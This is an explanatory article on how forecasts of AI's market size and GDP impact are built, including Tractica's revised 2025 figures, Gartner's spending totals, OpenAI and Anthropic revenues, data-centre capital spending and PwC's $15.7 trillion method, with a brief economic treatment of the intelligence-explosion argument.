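# Forecasts of AI's economic scale and of an intelligence explosion, and how far they can be trusted

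## What the forecasts measure: sales, investment, GDP and the speed of research

Since about 2016, market researchers, banks and consultancies have published large figures for what artificial intelligence (AI) will be worth. Some are market forecasts, which are estimates of how much buyers will spend on AI products in a given year. Others are GDP forecasts, which are estimates of how much larger output will be with AI than without it. The best-known GDP forecast is the consultancy PwC's $15.7 trillion for 2030. The intelligence-explosion argument is older. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that AI able to design better AI would improve itself at a runaway pace.

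Market forecasts measure sales in dollars. GDP forecasts measure output in dollars, relative to a hypothetical baseline that nobody can observe. The self-improvement argument concerns only the speed of research. Converting one of these measures into another requires extra assumptions, a step that people who quote the figures often skip.

### From sales to GDP

Revenue is the money a firm receives from sales. Value added is revenue minus what the firm paid other firms for materials, energy and services, which economists call intermediate inputs. What remains goes to wages, taxes and profit. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by all producers in a country in a year. Adding up sales instead gives a bigger number, because it counts the same goods more than once. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives the example of a birthday cake, where the eggs count in the farmer's sales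 and again in the price of the baker's cake.

Larch, an invented firm, sells AI transcription to lawyers. It charges a law firm $100 and pays a cloud company $40 for computing. The law firm then sells $300 of legal work to a household. In this simplified example, nobody in the chain buys anything else.

| Firm | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $40 | $0 | $40 |
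| Larch | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Law firm | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Total | $440 | $140 | $300 |

GDP comes to $300, which is what the household paid. Larch's $100 of AI sales contribute $60 of that. An analyst who counts both Larch and the cloud company as AI companies will report a market of $140, although the two firms together added only $100. If the cloud company is abroad, its $40 counts toward another country's GDP.

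By AI's contribution to GDP, economists usually mean the difference between GDP with AI and GDP in an imagined baseline without it, so even the $60 does not measure it. Suppose that before Larch existed, the law firm paid a typing bureau $100 for the same transcripts. The household's bill is still $300, so GDP has not changed, and it rises only when the typists produce something else. If the software instead frees enough of the lawyers' time for a second $300 client, GDP could rise by as much as $300, three times Larch's sales. AI's effect on GDP can therefore be smaller or larger than the AI market.

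Journalists fairly often confuse economic gains with revenue. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay described PwC's GDP gains as "revenue from AI". *AI’s Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts* (O'Sullivan, 2023) presented the consultancy McKinsey's estimate of economic potential as what the AI market "could soon rake in" each year.

Economists can also calculate GDP by adding up spending. IMPLAN's *Measures of GDP* gives the standard identity: consumption, plus private investment, plus government spending, plus exports minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment while it is being built. If a company spends $100 on one, including $60 on imported chips, investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $60 and GDP rises by $40. GDP rises even if nobody finds a good use for the building. Any productivity gain from the AI running there comes later and is a separate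 quantity.

### Use that costs little or nothing

Suppose Larch also offers a free version, and a retired teacher would want $30 a month to give it up. The teacher pays nothing, so this use adds nothing to GDP. Economists call the $30 consumer surplus. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, defines consumer surplus as the gap between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price.

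In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the value of generative AI to users in the United States. They offered each survey respondent one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The share refusing at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average valuation. In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by about 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion. The latest growth came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

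The sums depend heavily on a minority of devoted users. The median user wanted only about $11, while 12% turned down even $500, and the method counts no value above that cap. The offers were also hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with $14.2 billion of consumer revenue, but that is a forecast of worldwide spending in 2025, so it is only a rough guide to US sales. Collis has made a closer comparison, of $97 billion in US consumer benefit in 2024 with roughly $7 billion in US revenue. The ratio is uncertain, but the gap is wide enough that consumers probably get far more from these tools than they pay for them, and GDP includes almost none of that excess.

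### Yearly and cumulative, nominal and real

IDC, a market-research firm, predicted in 2024 that AI would add a cumulative $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The figure for 2030 alone was $4.9 trillion, or 3.5% of world GDP, according to Axios' *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (2024). IDC counted AI companies' revenue, their spending on chips, the construction and power behind data centres, adopters' efficiency gains, and spending by the industry's employees. Some of these items are sales and some are closer to GDP, and a chip that an AI company buys out of its revenue can be counted twice.

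A year later IDC (2025) raised the total to $22.3 trillion, "representing approximately 3.7%" of global GDP. According to another IDC page, the $22.3 trillion is cumulative, while the 3.7% is for 2030 alone. If $4.9 trillion is 3.5% of the world economy in 2030, the whole economy is about $140 trillion that year, and the cumulative total would be 16% of it.

Annual figures also get misreported as cumulative ones. In a 2023 report for Goldman Sachs, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%, which the Goldman Sachs summary put at almost $7 trillion. The think tank Third Way reported this as $7 trillion of "cumulative" GDP. Ten years at the higher level would add roughly $70 trillion, so over that period Third Way's wording understates the estimate about tenfold.

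Inflation makes a smaller but not trivial difference. Nominal figures use the prices of their own year, while real figures use the prices of a fixed base year. PwC's *Sizing the prize* uses 2016 prices. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 trillion in 2016 buys as much as about $1.5 trillion in 2030. Comparing a real GDP gain with a nominal sales forecast for 2030 therefore requires converting one of them first.

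### Compounding, levels and growth rates

Market forecasters usually quote a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would turn the starting figure into the final one. At 50% a year, $1 billion becomes $1.5 billion after one year, $2.25 billion after two, and $38.4 billion after nine. Growth in the last two years accounts for more than half of the final sum. After nine years at 40%, the total would be $20.7 billion, and at 60% it would be $68.7 billion, so an error of ten percentage points in the growth rate makes the final figure wrong by a factor of nearly two.

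GDP forecasts involve the same arithmetic at much lower rates, but a higher level of GDP is easily confused with a higher growth rate. In PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), world GDP rises from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without new AI, and is up to 14% higher in 2030 with it. Spread over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030, that 14% is about one extra percentage point of growth a year, since the thirteenth root of 1.14 is about 1.0101. The baseline already grows by about 3% a year, so AI would raise growth to at most about 4% a year over that period.

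The growth rate afterwards matters more. If growth then returns to 3%, the economy stays permanently 14% larger than it would have been. If growth stays at 4%, the economy is 62% larger after 50 years. PwC claimed only the first of these, and wrote that it did not expect AI to change the world's long-run growth rate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a similar pattern with smaller gains. It projects that US GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, with growth almost back to trend once adoption saturates. Growth stays 0.04 percentage points a year above trend because the sectors most exposed to AI were already growing faster than the others.

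Forecasts of annual growth also depend on how quickly a productivity gain arrives. In a worked example in Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023), AI makes cognitive work 30% more productive. Cognitive work is 60% of all labour, so overall productivity rises by 18%. This adds 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if the gain is spread over ten years, but only 0.8 if it is spread over twenty.

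PwC's *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025) equates those 15 points by 2035 with about one extra point of growth a year. PwC measures growth from 2023, so the 15 points are 15% of the 2023 economy, not of 2035 output. If the 2023 economy is 100 and would have grown by 30% without AI, output in 2035 would be 145 instead of 130. That is 11.5% higher, or 0.9 points of extra growth a year.

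### Forecasts, scenarios and potentials

A forecast states what its maker thinks will probably happen. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the UN's climate panel (IPCC), says a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A scenario is the outcome that follows from a chosen set of assumptions. It may have a low probability, as the OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* notes. A potential is what would be available if adoption and everything else went as the modeller assumes, and it is usually expressed with "could" or "up to".

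Most of the best-known GDP figures are scenarios or potentials. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* tells readers to treat its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as direct estimates of growth. The 15 points of 2025 come from the most optimistic of three scenarios, and the others give 8% and 1%. PwC's methodology, *Value in motion*, says the modellers did not set out "to produce a singular prediction". They assumed that adopting AI raises productivity by 33% in the optimistic scenario, 17% in the middle one and 1% in the pessimistic one. Much of the spread in the results therefore comes from these assumptions, and PwC attached no probabilities to the scenarios. *Forecasts and projections*, from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, suggests checking whether a number is a forecast or a projection and then looking for the assumptions behind it.

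### Productivity, elasticity and the speed of research

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers get more machines, or because the economy gets more out of the workers and machines it has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, isolates the latter. The statisticians' method, set out in BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, goes back to the economist Robert Solow. Write output as Q = A × f(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Then

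growth of A = growth of Q − (capital's weight × growth of K) − (labour's weight × growth of L).

The weights are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, which sum to one. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, with weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, leaving 0.8 for TFP. Labour productivity grows by 2%, of which 1.2 points come from extra capital per worker. A data-centre boom can therefore raise output per hour without raising TFP. TFP is the growth not accounted for by the measured inputs, so it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology.

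Those weights are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With an elasticity of 0.4, 10% more capital yields roughly 4% more output, and doubling capital multiplies output by 2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.32. PwC uses the word more loosely, for the effect of going from no AI to some rather than of a 1% change. Its elasticity of 0.33 for AI adoption means that a firm becomes 33% more productive when it adopts AI.

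The argument about self-improving AI also depends on an elasticity, this time of research rather than output. One common measure of progress in AI is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much computing power to reach the same performance. Suppose human researchers double it once a year, and AI assistants cut that to six months, making research twice as fast. This is recursive self-improvement in the sense that AI is helping to make better AI, but the pace may stay at the new rate. For self-sustaining acceleration, the doublings would have to keep arriving sooner, after six months, then five, then four, with no additional people or chips. Whether they would depends on how much efficiency rises for each 1% of additional research effort. Even then, faster research may not raise revenue, because a model that needs half the chips may sell for half the price.

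## The size of the AI market: forecasts for 2025 and 2030 against actual sales

Forecasts of the AI market are hard to check because it is unclear which sales count as AI. Otherwise they should be the easiest of these figures to check, since companies record what they sell. Analysts' forecasts for 2025 ranged from about $36 billion to $391 billion. Figures for actual spending that year vary even more. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, took in about $18 billion between them, while the research firm Gartner counts $1.76 trillion as AI spending.

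### How analysts build a market forecast

Analysts usually start with a list of use cases, the jobs that customers might pay AI to do. For each one, they estimate how many customers will adopt it by a given year and how much each will pay. As an invented example, if 2% of 20,000 hospitals pay $50,000 each this year for software that reads X-rays, that use case is worth $20 million. If 30% of them pay $40,000 each nine years from now, it is worth $240 million. The analyst repeats this for every use case, adds up the results for each year, works out the compound annual growth rate, and publishes the final year's total as the headline. Nobody can know nine years ahead whether 30% of hospitals will buy the software or 45%, and the higher guess would raise this use case's value by half.

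*Artificial Intelligence Revenue to Reach $36.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025*, an August 2016 press release from the market-research firm Tractica, forecast that yearly AI revenue would grow from $643.7 million in 2016 to $36.8 billion in 2025. Tractica based the forecast on 191 use cases in 27 industries. The largest was algorithmic trading, according to Feldman's *Market for Artificial Intelligence Projected to Hit $36 Billion by 2025* (2016), and Tractica assumed that AI would trade roughly half of all investment assets by 2025. It expected ten use cases to make up about 40% of the software market that year, so much of the total depended on guesses about how widely those ten would be adopted.

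Research firms publish press releases for free and charge for the full reports. ABI Research's *AI Market* (2024), a 12-page presentation, sold for $1,950 and up. The likely buyers are companies that sell AI and their investors, and some of them want a large number to show others. Microsoft cited Constellation Research's forecast of a $100 billion market by 2025 in a blog post, *16 Startling Statistics Forecasting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where it told readers AI was here to stay. Research firms therefore have a reason to prefer high figures and little reason to check old ones. That doesn't prove any particular forecast is inflated, and Forrester, which has the same kinds of customers, published one of the lowest.

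Journalists have also done little to check these forecasts. In April 2018, Deng's *Global market for AI* presented Tractica's $37 billion forecast as the finding of a new report, four months after Tractica had raised the forecast to more than double that figure. The trade site MacTech printed another firm's forecast as $169 million in 2025, up from $4 million in 2016, but the figures were evidently in billions.

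### Tractica's moving figure for 2025

Tractica raised its forecast of AI software revenue in 2025 five times by January 2020. A mid-2017 edition put the figure at $59.8 billion. *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $89.8 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2017) followed in December, and the firm reused that title with a larger figure in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

| Edition | Revenue in starting year | Forecast for 2025 | Implied yearly growth | Use cases |
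|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $0.64 billion (2016) | $36.8 billion | 57% | 191 |
| Mid-2017 | $1.4 billion (2016) | $59.8 billion | 52% | |
| December 2017 | $3.2 billion (2016) | $89.8 billion | 45% | 266 |
| 2018 | $8.1 billion (2018) | $105.8 billion | 44% | 294 |
| April 2019 | $9.5 billion (2018) | $118.6 billion | 43% | 315 |
| January 2020 | | $126.0 billion | | more than 330 |

Tractica's forecast for the AI market in 2025 more than doubled between August 2016 and December 2017, even though the firm expected slower growth. In the first forecast, it expected the market to multiply 57 times by 2025, and in the second, only 28 times. The forecast rose because Tractica's figure for 2016 had gone up fivefold. Had the firm applied its original multiple to the new 2016 figure, it would have forecast about $183 billion.

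Tractica explained the December 2017 upgrade by "an improved outlook for a number of specific use cases". A better outlook can justify a higher figure for 2025, but not for 2016, which was already over. The list of use cases grew by 39%, which explains part of the change. It would lift $0.64 billion to about $0.9 billion if the new cases were as large as the old ones. The remaining increase, to $3.2 billion, must have come mostly from counting more kinds of revenue within each use case or from finding sales that the analysts had missed. So changes in definition and measurement probably explain most of the jump between 2016 and 2017. The label also changed from "AI revenue" to "AI software revenue", which sounds narrower, although the figure was larger. Feldman, writing in 2016, could only assume that the original figure included hardware.

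After 2017 the growth rate hardly changed, but the list of use cases kept getting longer. The 2018 edition listed 294 use cases, of which only 165 were distinct. The rest were the same jobs repeated in other industries. Between December 2017 and January 2020 the list grew by about 24% and the forecast by 40%. In April 2019 Tractica raised its 2025 figure by 12%, citing faster adoption and 21 new use cases. It had also raised its estimate for 2018 by 17%, which alone would more than account for the increase.

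### A low forecast and a high one

Forrester expected much less. *Artificial Intelligence Software Growth Will Fall Below Current Investor Projections* (2020) put the AI software market at $37 billion in 2025, while investors were projecting $150 billion to $200 billion. *Sizing The AI Software Market* gave two reasons: most makers of business software were adding AI features without charging for them, and companies that built AI for their own use were not selling it, so neither produced AI sales. Forrester also expected revenue growth to flatten in 2024, once every product had AI and no vendor could charge extra for it.

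Grand View Research, by contrast, raised its forecast for 2025. Speech Technology's *AI Market to Reach $35.8 Billion by 2025* reported an early forecast by the firm of $35.87 billion in direct revenue plus $58.96 billion in "enabled" revenue, apparently sales of other products that AI makes possible. By February 2020, Grand View Research (2020) was forecasting $390.9 billion for 2025. It expected growth of 46.2% a year from 2019, which implies a market of about $40 billion in 2019, already more than the direct revenue it had once predicted for 2025.

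The 2020 forecast appeared to come true almost exactly. AI Magazine (2025) put the 2025 global AI market at $391 billion, citing Grand View Research. Since the same firm supplied both the forecast and the outcome, the match is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. It shows only that Grand View's two estimates agree, and an outsider would need to know which sales the firm counted to learn more.

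### What customers spent in 2025

The narrowest measure is the revenue of the companies that make the leading models. The research group Epoch AI put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. A year earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing firm it is well above sales for the year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, but its actual revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, as the Swedish outlet Realtid reported in *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*. OpenAI's revenue that year was nearly three times as large, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of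 Its IPO*, so the two companies together took in about $18 billion.

Chip sellers earned far more. In 2016 Feldman used Tractica's forecast to estimate that the chip maker Nvidia might earn $5 billion a year from deep learning by 2025, and perhaps much more. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the year before. Nvidia therefore took in roughly $57 billion in a single quarter of 2025, most of it from data centres.

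Gartner's total is the broadest, covering servers, chips, consulting, and phones and PCs with AI built in. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast AI spending of $1.5 trillion for that year. Four months later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 figure at $1.76 trillion, 17% higher, although most of the year had already passed when it made the first forecast. The total also includes both AI servers and the rental of AI computing from cloud companies. Unless Gartner subtracts one from the other, it counts a server twice when a cloud company buys it and then rents it out.

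Gartner's May 2026 table, reproduced in full in Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026*, breaks down AI spending for 2025. AI models account for only $15.5 billion. Including the platforms on which companies develop AI and the data they buy for it brings the total to $44 billion. AI software, which apparently covers applications with AI features, is a separate category at $283 billion. Infrastructure accounts for $976 billion.

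| What counts as AI | Amount in 2025 | Nearest forecasts for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic during the year | about $18 billion | none |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at year-end | $30.4 billion | Grand View's early figure ($36 billion) |
| Models, development platforms and data (Gartner) | $44 billion | Forrester ($37 billion), Tractica in 2016 ($36.8 billion) |
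| Models, platforms, data and AI software (Gartner) | $327 billion | Grand View in 2020 ($391 billion) |
| All AI spending (Gartner) | $1.76 trillion | none |

Forrester's forecast therefore looks about right if AI software means tools for building AI, and too low by a factor of nearly nine if it includes every application with AI inside. Tractica's last figure, $126 billion, is nearly three times the total under the narrow definition and less than half the total under the broad one. If Tractica's 2016 forecast covered software, hardware and services, as the structure of its report suggests, it should be compared with Gartner's full $1.76 trillion, and it was too low by a factor of 48.

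A forecast can also get the total right for the wrong reasons. Forrester expected its largest segment, platforms for general-purpose AI, to reach $13 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that, largely with products that hardly existed in 2020. Forrester also expected growth to flatten in 2024, which did not happen. It was right that a lot of AI would arrive inside existing software at no clear price, which is why the $283 billion in Gartner's software line depends so much on the convention used to count it. But it did not foresee that people and companies would pay directly for a general-purpose model.

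### Revenue in 2026

Sales grew much faster in 2026 than in any of these market forecasts. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $81 billion on October 31, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). To calculate this figure, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue. Under standard accounting rules, third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, compared with $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. A full year at the third-quarter level would bring in about $68 billion.

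The total for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Subtracting the second and third quarters leaves $4.7 billion for the first, slightly more than for the whole of 2025.

OpenAI's figure is less certain. News reports put its annualised revenue near $70 billion in September and near $50 billion in October. Dina (2026) traced the discrepancy in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The *Financial Times* attributed the higher figure to investors who had tried to restate OpenAI's sales in a form comparable with Anthropic's. The Information, a technology news site, attributed it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that annualised revenue had grown by 70% between June and September. An earlier report of more than $40 billion had also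 included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, although OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. OpenAI told investors to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

The two companies count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 of sales and $20 of costs, which is gross accounting, or $80 of sales, which is net. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic reports gross, which makes its reported revenue larger than if it reported net, as some competitors do. With that caveat, the two companies together had about $120 billion of annualised revenue at the end of September 2026, roughly four times the figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI nine months earlier.

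The *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reproduces a Statista forecast, from March 2025 data, of $103.5 billion for the entire generative-AI market in 2026. OpenAI expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, and analysts expect about $52 billion for Anthropic. Together, the two companies would account for 85% of Statista's market, before counting Google, Microsoft or any Chinese firm.

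### Forecasts and projections for 2030

Market researchers disagree about 2030 as widely as they did about 2025. Statista forecasts $356 billion for generative AI in 2030 and, in *AI Trends*, $827 billion for AI as a whole, up from $244 billion in 2025. Grand View Research (2025) forecast $1,811.75 billion, exactly the same figure as in an earlier edition that measured growth from 2023. Only the annual growth rate had changed, from 37.3% to 36.6%. A fresh estimate of demand would be very unlikely to match the old one to the nearest $10 million, so Grand View probably kept the end point and recalculated the rate.

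In May, Gartner (2026) forecast AI spending of $2.59 trillion for 2026, 47% more than in 2025, and $3.49 trillion for 2027, the last year its forecast covers. For AI infrastructure alone, S&P Global (2026) expects revenue outside North America to grow from $135 billion in 2025 to $531 billion in 2030, based on the sum of its regional figures.

AI companies publish or leak projections of their own, and OpenAI's have a short track record. A leak in April 2025 showed OpenAI projecting $129 billion of revenue for 2029, up from less than $4 billion in 2024. Battelle (2025) called this fantasy in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years*, because revenue would have to double every year for five years. Doubling from $4 billion gives $16 billion in 2026 and $32 billion in 2027. OpenAI now expects $36 billion in 2026, which would put it more than a year ahead of that path. It would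 then need to grow 53% a year to reach $129 billion in 2029.

OpenAI has raised its revenue targets. In February 2026 it projected more than $280 billion for 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Forecasts Its Revenue Will Top $280 Billion In 2030*. By September, a company presentation put the figure at $350 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Reaching $350 billion would require revenue to grow 77% a year from 2026.

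The projections for Anthropic are larger. Goldman Sachs expects revenue of about $685 billion in 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue by 2030*. According to Realtid, Goldman forecasts $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. Goldman was earning fees for selling Anthropic's shares to the public at the time, and it presented the forecast to a potential investor, so it had an interest in a high number. New Street Research, a brokerage, forecast $505 billion for 2030 in the week of the share sale, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's own published target extends only to 2028, when it expects $190 billion to $200 billion.

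Before an earlier share sale in which it was also the lead bank, Goldman forecast that annual revenue at the AI division of Musk's SpaceX would grow from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Adding that to the projections for OpenAI and Anthropic gives $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030 for the three companies, well above Statista's forecast for the whole AI market. For comparison, analysts expect Amazon's total sales to be about $830 billion in 2026. Each projection may look plausible by itself even though the sum does not. The three companies compete to some extent for the same customers, so they could all meet their projections only if their combined revenue grew that large.

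### What the investment has to earn

Capital expenditure far exceeds AI revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, based on the sum of the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Together with Oracle, they have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but most of the recent growth is related to it.

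A rough calculation gives the revenue this spending requires. To earn a return of 10% a year on $100 of equipment that lasts five years, an owner has to collect about $26 a year on top of electricity and other running costs. The $1.15 trillion that the four companies will have spent in 2025 and 2026 therefore requires about $300 billion a year. If they keep spending $740 billion a year through 2030, the equipment bought from 2026 onwards will need to bring in about $980 billion in 2030. Buildings last longer than chips, and if the average life is eight years instead of five, the requirement falls to about $690 billion.

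Anthropic took in $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, and New Street expects it to spend nearly $314 billion on computing in 2030 out of $505 billion in revenue. In both cases computing takes about 60% of revenue. At that ratio, AI developers would need sales of roughly $500 billion a year to pay for all the equipment of 2025 and 2026 on their own, and $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion in 2030 if the building continues. The true requirement is lower, because the cloud companies also use these machines for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Still, continuing to build at the 2026 rate makes sense only if sales come close to the combined projections of $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion, or if the machines' owners earn a great deal from AI in their other products.

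The developers' obligations are easier to compare with their sales. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages $106 billion a year, more than the company's current annualised revenue. Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing under some contracts, even if it uses less. To keep earning $1.70 for each dollar it spends on computing, it would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, a little below its target for 2028. Anthropic could still pay these bills if it missed Goldman's forecast for 2030 by a wide margin.

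OpenAI has less room for a shortfall in sales. It projects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, so it will have to raise outside money even if its sales meet the plan. It expects to use up $278 billion of cash over the five years.

Falling prices make all of these targets harder to judge. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If prices fell as fast as costs and customers never wanted a better model, they would have to use 13 times as much AI each year to keep revenue level, and 26 times as much to double it. So far, customers have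 both used more AI and moved to better models, and revenue has soared. If that demand weakened, revenue could fall quickly, because most customers who pay by usage can cut back at once, while developers would still owe their minimum payments for computing.

Some of the demand for computing also comes from AI companies in which the sellers have invested. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*, and both sell it computing. Money they invest in Anthropic can return to them as cloud revenue, and Ehsan points out that outsiders cannot tell how much cloud demand would exist without this investment. This makes cloud companies' sales weaker evidence of demand for AI. The problem affects Anthropic's own sales much less, since more than 11,900 customers each paid the company at least $100,000 over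 the past year.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), cited worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Later in November, however, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they traded near $100 on the first day. Share prices depend on expected profits and interest rates as well as sales, and AI revenue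 was still rising when they fell.

The main reason to think the projections will be met is current growth. Anthropic could reach Goldman's projection of $136 billion for 2027 by growing about 6% a month from its October level, less than half its growth rate that month. PYMNTS reported that investors had earlier cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion. If that figure was annualised revenue, Anthropic passed it two months early. OpenAI is ahead of the projection that Battelle thought absurd.

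The argument against these forecasts is that such fast growth has to slow, and has begun to. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 146% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. The company warned investors that growth in its annualised revenue will slow, perhaps sharply. Goldman does not expect Anthropic to generate more cash than it spends over a full year until 2030. On present evidence, the projections for 2027 look reachable and Anthropic's target for 2028 looks plausible. The 2030 figures require sales to keep growing by 75% to 90% a year from a base that is already tens of billions of dollars, and one year of very fast growth is not enough to show that sales will do so.

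## How consultancies reached trillions of dollars of added GDP by 2030

The projections for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division add up to at most $1.4 trillion of sales in 2030. PwC forecasts $15.7 trillion of extra GDP that year, in 2016 prices, which is more than ten times as much. Both could come true, because most of the gain PwC expects would go to the users of AI. But the larger figure can't be checked against company accounts, so any confidence in it has to come from how PwC calculated it.

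The firm published its headline estimate in June 2017 and the method in February 2018. Its economists scored possible uses of AI by how much they would benefit customers, and separately estimated how much AI would raise workers' productivity. They then fed both sets of results into a model of the world economy.

### From use cases to percentages

PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer collected nearly 300 uses of AI, some already in operation and others still hypothetical. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how far it could personalise a product, improve its quality and save the customer time. For quality, a 5 meant the improvement was a matter of life and death, as with a car that avoids accidents, and a 1 meant the customer would hardly notice it. Health, education and other public services averaged 4.3 for personalisation, while energy and mining averaged 1.0.

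The team had to convert these scores into percentages for its economic model. For personalisation, it used a survey by Deloitte, another consultancy, to calculate that consumers would pay 25% more on average for a personalised product. It assigned this full premium to a score of 5 and no premium to a score of 1. It then treated the premium as an increase in the variety of goods on sale, using an American study of new brands. Deloitte had asked about clothes, holidays, soft drinks and a dozen other product lines, but the survey did not cover most of health, education and public services, the sector with the highest score.

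PwC found no suitable research on quality, so it asked its own economists in Britain to estimate the smallest benefit to consumers that could reasonably correspond to each score. It described this step as less robust than the others.

### The productivity estimate

In 2017 nobody had data on AI use by industry and country, so PwC instead used the stock of software, databases, computers and machinery per worker between 1997 and 2015, and estimated how labour productivity had changed along with it. Having 10% more of this equipment per worker went with about 2% more output per hour in northern Europe (an elasticity of 0.21), 5% more in North America (0.51) and 9% more in China (0.94). Applying these estimates to AI assumes that AI affects productivity as the older equipment did.

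The team then estimated how much AI each worker would have by 2030. An earlier PwC study had calculated the probability that each occupation could be automated by then, and the team counted every job above 70% as automated. It assumed that firms would put part of the saved wages into AI, in line with the share of their investment that already went to such technologies. It then added spending on equipment that assists the remaining workers, based on the historical trend.

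Suppose a manufacturer has 100 workers and $1 million of software and machines, or $10,000 per worker. It automates 20 jobs and buys $200,000 of AI. It now has $1.2 million for 80 workers, or $15,000 each, which is 50% more than before. Multiplying that 50% by an elasticity of 0.5 gives a productivity gain of 25%. Half of that gain would appear even if the manufacturer bought no AI, because dividing the original $1 million among 80 workers raises the amount per worker by 25%. Under this method, predicting more job losses therefore raises the predicted productivity gain.

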